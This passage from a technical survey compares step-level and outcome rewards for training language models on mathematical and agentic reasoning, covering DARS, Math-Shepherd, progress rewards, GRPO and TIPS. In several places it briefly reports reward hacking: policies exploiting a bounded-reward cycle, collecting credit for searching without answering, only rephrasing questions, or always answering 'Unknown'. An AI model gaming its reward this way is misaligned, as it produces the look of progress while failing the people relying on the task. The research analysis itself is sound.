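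Φ = (1/M) Σ Sᵢwᵢ,

where Sᵢ is 1 if predicate i is currently verified and 0 otherwise. The reward for a step is the change in Φ, usually limited to the range from −0.3 to 0.3 and multiplied by a scale factor.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues give an example with four predicates. Predicates c₁ and c₂ are both prerequisites of c₃, which is a prerequisite of c₄. This happens to be the shape of the last four lines of the odd-number proof, with S2 as c₁, S3 as c₂, S4 as c₃ and S5 as c₄. When all four are verified, Φ is 1. If a step then breaks c₁, the contributions become 0 for c₁, 1 for c₂, e^(−λ) for c₃ and e^(−2λ) for c₄, so

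Φ = (1 + e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ))/4.

At λ = 1, Φ is about 0.38, so the step that broke c₁ loses 0.62 before the limit applies. Because c₂ does not depend on c₁, it keeps its full weight of 0.25. Repairing c₁ restores the weights of c₃ and c₄ and raises Φ to 0.75, and verifying c₁ again returns Φ to 1.

The faulty proof, by contrast, never establishes S2. The bad algebra therefore breaks a predicate that had no credit to lose, and its reward is 0. S3 then earns 0.25. If the annotator accepts S4 and S5 when judging them on their own, they earn 0.09 and 0.03. DARS thus distinguishes S3 from the lines that depend on the error, but it doesn't penalize the error. Only the missed credit and the separate reward for the whole response discourage it.

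Without the limit on rewards, Φ works like Ng and colleagues' potentials, so breaking and restoring the same predicate earns no net reward. With the limit, this cycle can produce a net gain. In a chain of three verified predicates, breaking the first gives a reward of −0.3, repairing it gives 0.3, and verifying it again gives another 0.3. A policy could in principle exploit this, as the simulated bicycle agent did, but such cycles occurred in only 1.2% to 1.5% of responses in three training runs and didn't become steadily more common.

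### What the DARS experiments found

Most of the experiments test agents that act over several turns. ALFWorld is a text-based household simulator, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and Search-R1 is a question-answering task with a search tool. The main baseline is GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, DARS reached 96.9% success and GiGPO 86.9% after the same number of training steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, both were close to 100%, at 98.6% and 98.1%. On WebShop, continuing to train a 7-billion-parameter GiGPO model with DARS added 4.2 points, but training longer with GiGPO alone added about two thirds as much. For the smaller model, longer training explained all of the gain.

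The experiment most relevant to independent steps compared two graphs on WebShop. In the *requirement graph*, the requested size and colour both depend on choosing the right type of product but not on each other. The other graph was a chain in the order of the agent's actions, where an error reduces the credit for everything after it. Success was 63.2% with the requirement graph and 49.0% with the chain, so using the wrong dependencies evidently lowers success. This doesn't show that the right graph is better than none, because GiGPO without any graph scored 65.9% at the same stage. DARS scored higher than GiGPO, at 67.7%, only without the limit of 0.3 on rewards.

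Another set of runs varied λ on ALFWorld:

| λ | Credit for work that depends on an unrepaired error | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full | 90.2 |
| 0.5 | Moderately reduced | 94.3 |
| 1 (default) | Strongly reduced | 91.4 |
| ∞ | None | 84.2 |

Hard masking, which gives no credit to steps that depend on an error, did worse than ignoring dependencies altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that dependent steps may contain something worth learning, or that a softer penalty may do less harm when the annotator is wrong. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. In separate runs, the small model's success rate was 86.0% with λ at 0 and 92.0% with λ at 1, and the large model's was 95.2% and 98.6%.

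The DARS researchers also tried a first-error reward, which credited the turns before the first mistake and used no graph. It improved on GiGPO by 3.2 points on ALFWorld, where each goal is a chain. On WebShop it lowered the task score, which counts partly met requirements, by 42 points, and on Search-R1 success fell to 0%. The policies failed because they earned credit for browsing and searching without ever buying or answering, not because the reward lacked a graph. On Search-R1, 96% of responses gave no answer. DARS's own graph reward fell to 0% there in the same way until the researchers added a reward for committing to an answer.

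The annotator is another weak point. Reviewers examined 54 of its annotations, chosen to include difficult cases, and found 63% correct, 22% with a minor error and 15% with a major one. When the annotator labelled the same 1,000 failed ALFWorld responses twice, its chance-corrected agreement with itself was 0.84 for verifications, 0.68 for invalidations and 0.59 for repairs, so the labels that matter most for tracing errors are the least repeatable. The main ALFWorld comparisons also rest on single training runs. Repeated tests of the trained models show how much their scores vary between tests, but not how much a second training run would have changed them.

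The gains were small for mathematics without tools. The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems. The method in the middle row uses the same annotations but combines them into one score for the whole response.

| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.48 | 79.17 |
| DARS annotations, one score per response | 56.90 | 79.13 |
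| DARS, credit for each step | 58.23 | 79.50 |

Assigning credit to particular steps clearly helped the smaller model, which scored 1.3 points higher than it did with a single score. For the larger model, the differences are within the noise. Only 3.5% of the credited segments received negative credit for the smaller model and 1.2% for the larger one, so these runs tested rewards for progress much more than penalties for errors. A variant that penalized every broken predicate raised the negative share to around 20% but scored only 57.10 on the smaller model.

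The maths runs also used chains, in which each required result depends on the one before it. In a chain, S3 would count as dependent on S2 and earn 0.09 instead of 0.25.

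## What a step-level label measures

Line S3 of the faulty proof is the true statement that k(k + 1) is even. It received 0.25 under one dependency graph and 0.09 under another, and its change in prefix value was 0. A person marking the proof line by line would probably give it a 1. The first two numbers differ because the graphs have different dependencies. The others differ because "step reward" can refer to several quantities.

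*Validity* is whether a step follows from the problem and the lines before it. *Prefix value* is the chance that the policy succeeds if it continues from the end of the step. *Progress* is how much the step changed that chance. A fourth kind of reward comes from outcomes alone. A model learns to predict whether whole responses succeed, and its probabilities are used to calculate each token's share of the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* notes that a logically correct step doesn't necessarily make a correct answer more likely. S3 is an example.

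### Judging validity

The direct way to label validity is to ask experts. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts marked the earliest error, if any, in each of 3,400 model-written solutions. Errors included bad algebra, bad logic and missing justifications. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed.

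Even so, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions. On the flawed solutions it kept from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time. They had reference solutions to consult because they hesitated without them. Validity has a clear definition, but experts often disagree about where a solution to a hard problem first goes wrong.

A language model can mark the steps more cheaply. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model check every step of 860,000 solutions.

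### Estimating prefix values from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimates this without judging the step itself. A model called the *completer* continues the solution several times from the end of the step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The *soft label* is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

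Suppose a reliable grader checks finished versions of the odd-number proof, and the true prefix values are 0.7 after S1 and 0.1 after the faulty S2. If six of eight continuations from S1 succeed, the soft label for S1 is 0.75. With a true value of p and N continuations, the label's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For S1 this is √(0.7 × 0.3/8) ≈ 0.16, so a label anywhere from about 0.4 to 1 would be unsurprising.

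The hard label does worse on S2. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the bad algebra is labeled correct more often than not. With four continuations the figure is 34%, and with sixteen it is 81%. Sampling more continuations makes the soft label more accurate, but it also makes the hard label more likely to mark a bad step like this one as correct.

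Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew. They still trained on hard labels, which fit a standard language-model pipeline, and found little difference between verifiers trained on hard and soft labels.

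Hard problems cause the opposite mistake. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases and the step gets a 0. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) says that hard labels overestimate a step's value and soft labels underestimate it, because a limited model rarely finds the solution. The soft label is an unbiased estimate of this completer's chance of success from the step, but it underestimates the chance a better completer would have.

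Labelling ten steps with eight continuations each takes 80 continuations, and Yuan and colleagues put the total computation at 38.8 times that of training an outcome reward model. A chain of thought with 150 steps would need 1,200 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of continuations with a binary search. The search samples continuations from the middle of the solution, looks for the error in the second half if any of them succeeds and in the first half if none does, and repeats. For 150 steps, this takes at most eight rounds, or 64 continuations. The search assumes that a solution stays wrong after its first error, so it can pick the wrong step if a later step repairs the error.

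Rollouts also need an outcome that can be checked. Matching final answers doesn't work for proofs, since any continuation can end with "so 8 divides n² − 1", even if the argument before it is wrong. A proof needs a grader for the whole argument, and a program needs tests.

Rollout labels are noisy but can still be useful in training. When Wang and colleagues used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Training with an outcome reward model instead reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

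### Measuring progress

A prefix value gives a step credit for everything before it. After a good S1, the sentence "Recall that n is a whole number" has a prefix value of 0.7 although it contributes nothing. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the value before the step, which leaves 0. The paper also describes a search that has to choose between two partial solutions, one whose last step lowered a high chance of success by 0.05 and one whose last step raised a low chance by 0.20. A search that keeps the highest prefix values keeps the first solution, even though its last step made success less likely.

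The subtraction adds noise, because both estimates have errors. With eight continuations at each end, the standard error of S2's progress is about 0.19. The bad algebra's −0.6 is clearly below zero, but the correct version's +0.2 is only about one standard error above it. Measuring S1's +0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 would take 180 continuations at each end. Setlur and colleagues train a model on many such estimates to predict progress, so they don't have to sample new continuations for every step.

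They also argue that a different policy, the *prover*, should write the continuations, partly because rewarding a policy with its own advantages gives the same update as rewarding only the outcome. The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose it makes K attempts, each correct with probability p, and succeeds if any of them is correct. Its chance of success is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With K = 4, the faulty S2 cuts that chance from 99% to 34%. With K = 32, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 97%, so the same mistake makes little difference.

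In the paper's search experiments, K = 4 worked best for most models. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a 9-billion-parameter policy. Progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over a learned outcome reward model and reached that model's accuracy about six times faster. These results support using progress as a training signal, but they also mean that a progress label depends on both the step and the model that continues from it.

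### Rewards inferred from outcomes

Yuan and colleagues get token-level rewards without labelling any steps. They write the reward for a whole response y as

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π is the model being trained, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the scale. In one version, training pushes σ(r) towards 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. At β = 0.05, a token that π makes twice as likely as the reference model does earns 0.035, and one that it makes ten times less likely earns −0.115. A step's reward is the sum over its tokens.

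The running total of step rewards after any prefix provably equals β log E[exp(r/β)], where r is the finished response's reward and E averages over the reference model's continuations. This value lies between the ordinary average, which the soft label estimates, and the maximum, which the hard label is meant to estimate. At β = 0.05, it is close to the maximum. For example, if finished responses scored exactly 1 or 0, a prefix with a 10% chance of success would get 0.88, and one with a 70% chance would get 0.98.

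The proof holds for any π, even an untrained one. It shows that the token rewards are consistent with the model's own scores for complete responses, but not that those scores are right. As with Qiu and colleagues' sentence rewards, the labels constrain only the totals. The experiments, like RewardBench, test only choices between finished solutions. Yuan and colleagues' models were better than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd at picking the best of several finished solutions, with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't help further.

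*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these rewards in reinforcement learning. In its method, PRIME, the policy writes several responses, and a verifier checks the final answers or runs the tests. The reward model learns from those results, and its token rewards supplement the outcome reward. Because the reward model keeps learning from the policy's latest responses, the policy has less chance to exploit a fixed set of errors in the reward model.

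After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards inferred from outcomes averaged 41.0% on seven tests, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. On the two programming tests, the inferred rewards raised the scores from 28.3% to 31.1% and from 26.7% to 27.5%. So these rewards can speed up learning on maths and code, whether or not they locate errors.

### The process reward inside GRPO

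Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO contains a step-level signal whenever responses in a group begin with the same text, even though it copies one advantage to every token in a response.

The earlier group of four rollouts had rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and advantages 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the successful rollout and one failed rollout both open with S1, and the other two open differently, the tokens of S1 receive 0.75 once and −0.25 once, an average of 0.25. This average equals the mean reward of the two rollouts that share S1 (0.5) minus the group's mean reward (0.25). In effect, GRPO has estimated the prefix value of S1 from two continuations. The theorem assumes that every token in the group has equal weight and that the algorithm makes one update per batch.

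How much this matters depends on how much text the rollouts share. Sullivan and Koller found some overlap in 99.8% of groups of six rollouts, and the shared portion grew during training. However, a group counts as overlapping if just two rollouts start with the same word. Once a rollout diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens get a plain outcome reward, which is a prefix value estimated from a single sample. In a long solution, the decisive error may well come after that point.

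Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the hidden reward. In their example, three responses with rewards of 1, 0 and 0 share a prefix. The prefix's average reward of 0.33 is below the group's average of 0.42, so its advantage is −0.22 after GRPO's usual scaling. Training therefore discourages the opening of the group's best response, and it counts the penalty three times, once for each response that shares the prefix. To fix this, Sullivan and Koller divide each token's contribution by the number of responses that share it. This raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 7.4 points in three of four comparisons and lowered it by 0.2 points in the fourth. The change removes the tripling but leaves the advantage negative, which is correct as an estimate of the prefix's value because most responses with that opening failed.

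### Where the labels disagree

The proof can be turned into a question with a checkable answer: what is the largest whole number that divides n² − 1 for every odd n? The answer is 8. The table shows labels for several steps, based on made-up success rates. The chance of success before each step is 0.7, except before the correction, where it is 0.1. Hard labels use eight continuations.

| Step | What counts as success | Valid? | Hard label | Prefix value | Progress |
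|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall that n is a whole number." | Answering 8 | Yes | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| n² − 1 = 4k² + 2k | Answering 8 | No | 1 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| n² − 1 = 4k² + 2k | A valid proof | No | 1 in 57% of cases | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| A correction of that line | A valid proof | Yes, but not under the first-error rule | 1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| "Could it be 16? No, n = 3 gives 8." | Answering 8 | Yes, taken as a whole | 1 | 0.8 | +0.1 |

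The true but useless first step gets full marks for validity and no credit for progress. Setlur and colleagues found that a policy rewarded with a strong prover's prefix values learned to do nothing but rephrase the question, since the prover could succeed from there anyway. *PRMBench* (2025) tests for redundant steps separately from soundness, because such steps take time without making a solution wrong.

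The false equation gets two very different sets of labels. A policy that only has to answer 8 can ignore its own algebra and try n = 3 and n = 5, which give 8 and 24. Zheng and colleagues checked solutions with correct final answers, written by twelve open models from 2024 or earlier, and found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Labels based on final answers therefore become less reliable as the problems get harder, and they measure the wrong thing for a proof, where the goal is a correct argument.

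Progress gives the most sensible labels for a repaired error, but the penalty for the error shrinks as the policy gets better at checking its work. A policy that would catch the error 95% of the time receives almost no penalty for making it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this issue by removing every step after the first one labelled incorrect when they build rollout labels.

Exploratory attempts are the hardest to label. Cui and colleagues point out that an incorrect step can help by ruling out a branch of the search. Trying 16 does this by showing that the answer can't be 16. But if the label covers only "Could it be 16?", a validity judge has nothing to mark, because a question makes no claim. A judge who reads it as a claim will call it false. Under a progress label, the credit goes to the second sentence, where the check happens. An attempt that fails and gives the policy no useful information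 gets roughly 0, or a negative label if it uses up space that the solution needed.

Rewards inferred from outcomes can vary in all of these rows because they depend on what the reward model has learned to associate with success. If correct solutions tend to include more checks, the words "No, n = 3 gives" could receive a positive reward even when the arithmetic after them is wrong.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes two methods, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that predict a step's correctness and its chance of leading to a correct solution separately, rather than using a single number for both. This seems sensible for proofs, because a writer needs to know both whether a line is true and whether it leads toward a complete proof.

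### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests validity directly. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting solutions without errors, so a model that accepts every solution scores 0.

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on labels from different sources and tested each model in two ways. One test, best-of-8, uses the reward model to choose one of eight solutions and counts how often the chosen solution's final answer is correct.

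| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors on ProcessBench, even with the least data. The new rollout labels were slightly ahead on best-of-8, although taking the most common of the eight answers did better still, at 66.2%. The label definitions roughly explain these results, since ProcessBench tests validity, which the annotators labelled, and best-of-8 depends on final answers, which rollouts estimate.

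The rollout-trained model's failures also fit the sampling argument. On grade-school problems it had the highest F1 of the four, at 74.0. On OlympiadBench it accepted only 41.3% of the flawless solutions, while the model trained on a judge's labels accepted 97.1%. If a completer rarely solves a problem, many correct steps get a 0, and the reward model learns to give correct steps low scores. Keeping only the solutions where rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was left about 40% of the data. Training on that subset matched training on the judge's labels on ProcessBench.

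Zhang and colleagues also found that, in existing process reward models, a large share of the lowest step scores fell on the final answer. This suggests that the models had partly turned into outcome reward models.

In late 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that open process reward models did worse on ProcessBench than general language models asked to criticise each step. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about as well as GPT-4o but worse than o1-mini. The reasoning judge that Xiong and colleagues trained in 2025 scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, although it learned from rollout labels. A judge that works through the algebra can therefore overcome some of the noise in its labels, so the label source is not the only limit on performance.

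In September 2026, Gan and colleagues reported that modelling breaks and repairs improved F1 by 9.2% over an ordinary process reward model trained in the same setup. Their model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM remained the strongest overall, which they attribute to its much larger supply of step labels. A model trained on pseudo-labels scored very low. All of these are small specialised models, so the results are better evidence about the labels than about how well the best general models of late 2026 can find a mistake.

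## Step-level feedback compared with checking only the outcome

Better step labels train models to find errors more accurately, but a policy may not need step labels to learn. Chen and colleagues suggest process supervision or verifier feedback for proofs and code, but step labels usually cost far more than an outcome check. If outcome checks alone can teach a policy to handle steps that depend on each other, much of the labelling effort is unnecessary.

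### The case for step labels

The best-known evidence for step labels comes from a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues, which compared two kinds of reward model on competition maths. One model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions, one step per line. Annotators marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a process reward model learned to predict the marks. An *outcome reward model* trained on 100 solutions per problem learned to predict only whether a solution's final answer was right.

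The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying its probabilities that each step is correct, so the score reflects whether every step is correct. If the lines of the faulty odd-number proof get 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the proof scores 0.06. A correct version with 0.9 on every line scores 0.59. The product also penalizes length, since adding ten harmless sentences at 0.9 each would lower the correct proof's score to 0.21.

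Each reward model then chose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process reward model chose correctly on 78.2% of them. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than picking the most common answer, and the gap between the two models widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent maths, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

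The training data were not comparable, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process model, whose annotated solutions were mostly chosen because they were convincing but ended in a wrong answer. A smaller experiment removed this difference by training three groups of small reward models on the same solutions, with the large process reward model replacing the annotators. The large model labeled every step for one group and the whole solution for another. The third group received only a check of the final answer.

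Step verdicts worked best at every dataset size, but whole-solution verdicts also clearly beat answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which an answer check marks as correct. Part of the advantage of step verdicts over answer checks therefore comes from catching these solutions, which a better outcome check, such as a reliable proof grader, would also catch. The rest presumably comes from knowing where the error is. However, the teacher in this experiment had itself learned from step labels, which may have favoured students trained the same way.

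In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that both kinds of supervision led to similar final performance on grade-school maths. Lightman and colleagues later used a stronger model, more human feedback and harder problems. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their results apply to choosing among finished solutions and don't show which feedback trains the better policy.

### Training on outcomes alone

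DeepSeek tried process reward models but decided against them, and its 2025 paper on R1 gives three reasons. First, fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, using a learned process reward model encourages reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training. DeepSeek still found these models good at reranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

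These objections are mostly about the cost and reliability of step feedback. They don't settle whether accurate step feedback would help if it were cheap.

By late 2026, outcome rewards from automatic checks had become the usual starting point in research on reasoning, and many papers examined what to add to them. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as hard to hack when the verifier is trustworthy, and process reward models as prone to bias and hacking. It aims to add step-level feedback to GRPO without losing the reliability of the outcome check. Researchers disagree about whether step-level feedback is needed. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, cite work on both sides, including an argument that outcome rewards are enough even for long tasks if the policy explores widely.

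### How many examples each kind of feedback needs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the difference between labelling every step and giving a single verdict matters less than one might expect, even though step labels seem to carry far more information. They consider a learner that has to find a better policy using a fixed dataset of N solutions, each with H steps, all written by one policy. With process supervision, the learner sees the reward of each step, while with outcome supervision it sees only the total, R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H.

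Their method turns outcome data into process data. It uses half of the data to fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, choosing the function whose totals best match the observed ones. It then fills in step rewards for the other half and runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. For any new policy, the error in its estimated average reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ)/N),

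where M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. C is a measure of coverage: the largest factor by which the new policy takes any particular step in any particular state more often than the old one did.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. A simpler argument would compare the probabilities of whole solutions, which can differ enormously. Suppose a solution has 20 independent steps, and at each one the new policy makes the better choice twice as often as the old policy. Then C is 2, but the new policy produces the best complete solution 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often.

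"No harder up to polynomial factors" still allows a large difference. Solving the bound for N gives a number of solutions proportional to H³, so doubling the number of steps, H, multiplies it by eight. This is an upper limit, and the number actually needed could be much lower.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, whereas a proof's validity is the product of its steps' validity labels. A proof can still satisfy the assumption, because a step's reward may depend on everything before it. Every line but the last can have a reward of 0, and the last line a reward of 1 if the entire proof is valid. But the "process" data then contain only zeros and the final verdict, so they add nothing to the outcome data. The theorem compares a total with its parts, not a verdict on a proof with the separate judgements annotators provide about whether S1, S2 and S3 are valid.

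Two further conditions are hard to meet for proofs. First, the candidate reward functions must include the true one, which here means a function that can check a complete proof. Second, C must be small. A language model's state is normally all the text so far, so the last step and its state identify the whole solution, and C becomes as large as the ratio for whole solutions. Guarantees for process supervision usually depend on C too, so outcome supervision may still be no harder, but neither guarantee is much use when C is this large.

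Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences between whole responses, provided the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. This gives some theoretical support to Qiu and colleagues' idea of learning sentence rewards from response preferences. But the bound concerns a policy's average total reward, so the learned function can still penalize the wrong sentence.

They also prove that any policy's advantages can serve as optimal process rewards, while its Q-values (the expected reward after each step) can lead to a worse policy. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that a policy rewarded with prefix values learned to rephrase the question.

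The comparison changes when the learner gathers its own data during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable coverage conditions, but also proves that learning from outcomes can be exponentially less efficient than learning from feedback on each step.

Even a polynomial gap could matter to anyone paying for labels. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) puts the gap at roughly n/ln n for a chain of n steps. Outcome supervision would need about 6.7 times as many examples as process supervision for 20 steps, and about 21.7 times as many for 100 steps. This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, since n/ln n grows more slowly than n, so it is within a polynomial factor. The task is also different, because Guo's learner produces a verifier that judges chains of reasoning, while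 theirs produces a policy.

The gap in the number of examples needed exists only under a condition that Guo calls *chain non-redundancy*. The class of models must contain at least two that give the same distribution of final answers but reason differently. Guo expects almost all practical classes to meet this condition. In a class that doesn't, the steps add no information beyond the final answer, so the two kinds of supervision need about the same number of examples.

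Guo imagines n models, each with one weak step where errors are twice as common. The other steps are slightly more reliable, so all n models succeed equally often. A learner can identify the weak step directly from step labels, but has to search for it when given only final answers.

Guo's proof is less convincing than the idea behind it. For T training examples and n steps, Guo states that the error is at most d·n·ln(T/n)/T under process supervision and at least d·n·ln(T)/T under outcome supervision, where d measures the complexity of the model class. The bounds differ only in their logarithms. With 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the second is just 1.5 times the first, so a factor of 6.7 has to come from the search argument instead. Guo also concedes that d may be around a billion for an 8-billion-parameter model, which makes the bounds useless at realistic dataset sizes.

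Guo's experiment on MATH gives more direct support. The average chain had 14.3 steps, for which the formula predicts a ratio of 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for errors in the step labels. Guo measured 4.8, which is close, but a ratio measured at one average length cannot show that the gap grows as n/ln n.

If a fraction q of step labels is wrong at random, the predicted ratio is multiplied by (1 − 2q)². Math-Shepherd's best hard labels disagreed with human ones 14% of the time, and at that rate the 20-step ratio would fall from 6.7 to about 3.5. At 30%, it would fall to 1.1, and step labels would have little advantage over checking only the outcome.

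### Learning to check steps from verdicts alone

A verifier can also learn to find errors without step labels to train on. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) introduced TIPS, which trains a language model to judge solutions. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if this last prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and the step labels are not checked.

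GRPO copies the resulting advantage to every token, including those in the written reasoning and the step labels. If careful checking tends to produce correct verdicts, training makes careful checking more likely. The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Labels used in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | None | 63.8 |
| The same model, Yuan and colleagues' token rewards | 3,200 outcomes | 26.7 |
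| The same model, Yuan and colleagues' token rewards | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| The same model, rollout-based training | Rollout labels for steps | 61.7 |
| The same model, TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| The same model, TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

TIPS scored 51 points higher than the token rewards of Yuan and colleagues, although both methods used the same kind of outcome label. The token rewards do poorly at finding errors even with 60 times as much data. TIPS probably does better because it lets the model work through the algebra before giving a verdict. Xiong and colleagues' reasoning judge had a similar advantage over a judge that classified steps directly. TIPS also beat much larger process reward models and two prompted models from 2026, GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3).

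Fan and colleagues offer an explanation from information theory. Let Y be the true step labels, D the true outcome, and Z the verifier's written reasoning. Let E be the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts reasoning, and p the rate at which its final verdicts are wrong. Then

I(Z; Y | E) ≥ H(D | E) − h(p) − H(D | Y, E).

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about which steps are correct. On the right, H(D | E) is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning starts. The second term, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), accounts for wrong verdicts. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if every step label were known.

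For a complete proof, that last term is 0, because a proof whose steps are all valid is valid. If the two outcomes are equally likely before the reasoning and the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the steps.

That isn't enough to locate an error. In a five-line proof, the first error could be in any of the five lines, or there could be none, and distinguishing these six possibilities can take up to 2.6 bits. Reasoning that consisted only of the word "wrong" would also satisfy the bound, because knowing that a proof is invalid gives some information about its steps. The evidence that TIPS teaches a model to locate errors therefore comes from its ProcessBench score rather than from the theorem.

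The formula is more useful for predicting when the method will fail. If the model can guess the outcome from superficial features, it doesn't need to check anything. If training doesn't reduce wrong verdicts, there is little to learn from. If the step labels don't determine the outcome, the model can reach a good verdict without checking the steps well. This last case may explain why the gains were smaller for agents that use tools over several turns, where TIPS improved average accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points.

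Tight coupling therefore makes outcome feedback more informative about steps when the verifier reasons before giving its verdict, although Chen and colleagues treat it as a reason to want feedback on the steps themselves. The benefit is greatest when the feedback is a reliable verdict on the whole argument, and smaller when it is based on the final answer, which can be right despite an error.

A verifier also has an easier task than a policy. It can get half its verdicts right by guessing, so its training soon includes both rewarded and unrewarded reasoning, whereas a policy gets no reward until it produces a complete correct solution.

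### When no solution succeeds

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* shows that this can fail badly. In its linear-algebra task, a model is given sentences such as "A crab cake at Harvest Table costs 17 dollars" and must work through a chain of 5 to 14 equations to find the price of another dish. Half of the problems lack a necessary equation, and the correct answer to those is "Unknown".

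GRPO with outcome rewards trained three small models to answer "Unknown" every time, which gave them an accuracy of exactly 50%. On a second task, about chains of logical implications, it raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 78.3% but left a 3-billion-parameter model at about 50%, the score expected from guessing.

When every rollout in a group fails, they all have the same outcome reward, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing. Step rewards could help because a failed solution can still contain several correct steps, but none of the ones the researchers tried gave a useful signal on either task. They varied the step boundaries (sentence ends, newlines or tags) and tried a language-model judge, a rule that compared intermediate values with the expected ones, and signals based on entropy. They also tried different ways of combining step and outcome rewards. The rewards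 that seemed plausible for one task didn't suit the other.

This comes close to a direct comparison of sentence-level, step-level and outcome rewards on tightly coupled reasoning. But the paper gives no scores for the process rewards, so readers cannot tell whether explicit steps did any better than sentences. It does show that replacing sentences with steps is not enough to make a process reward work. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

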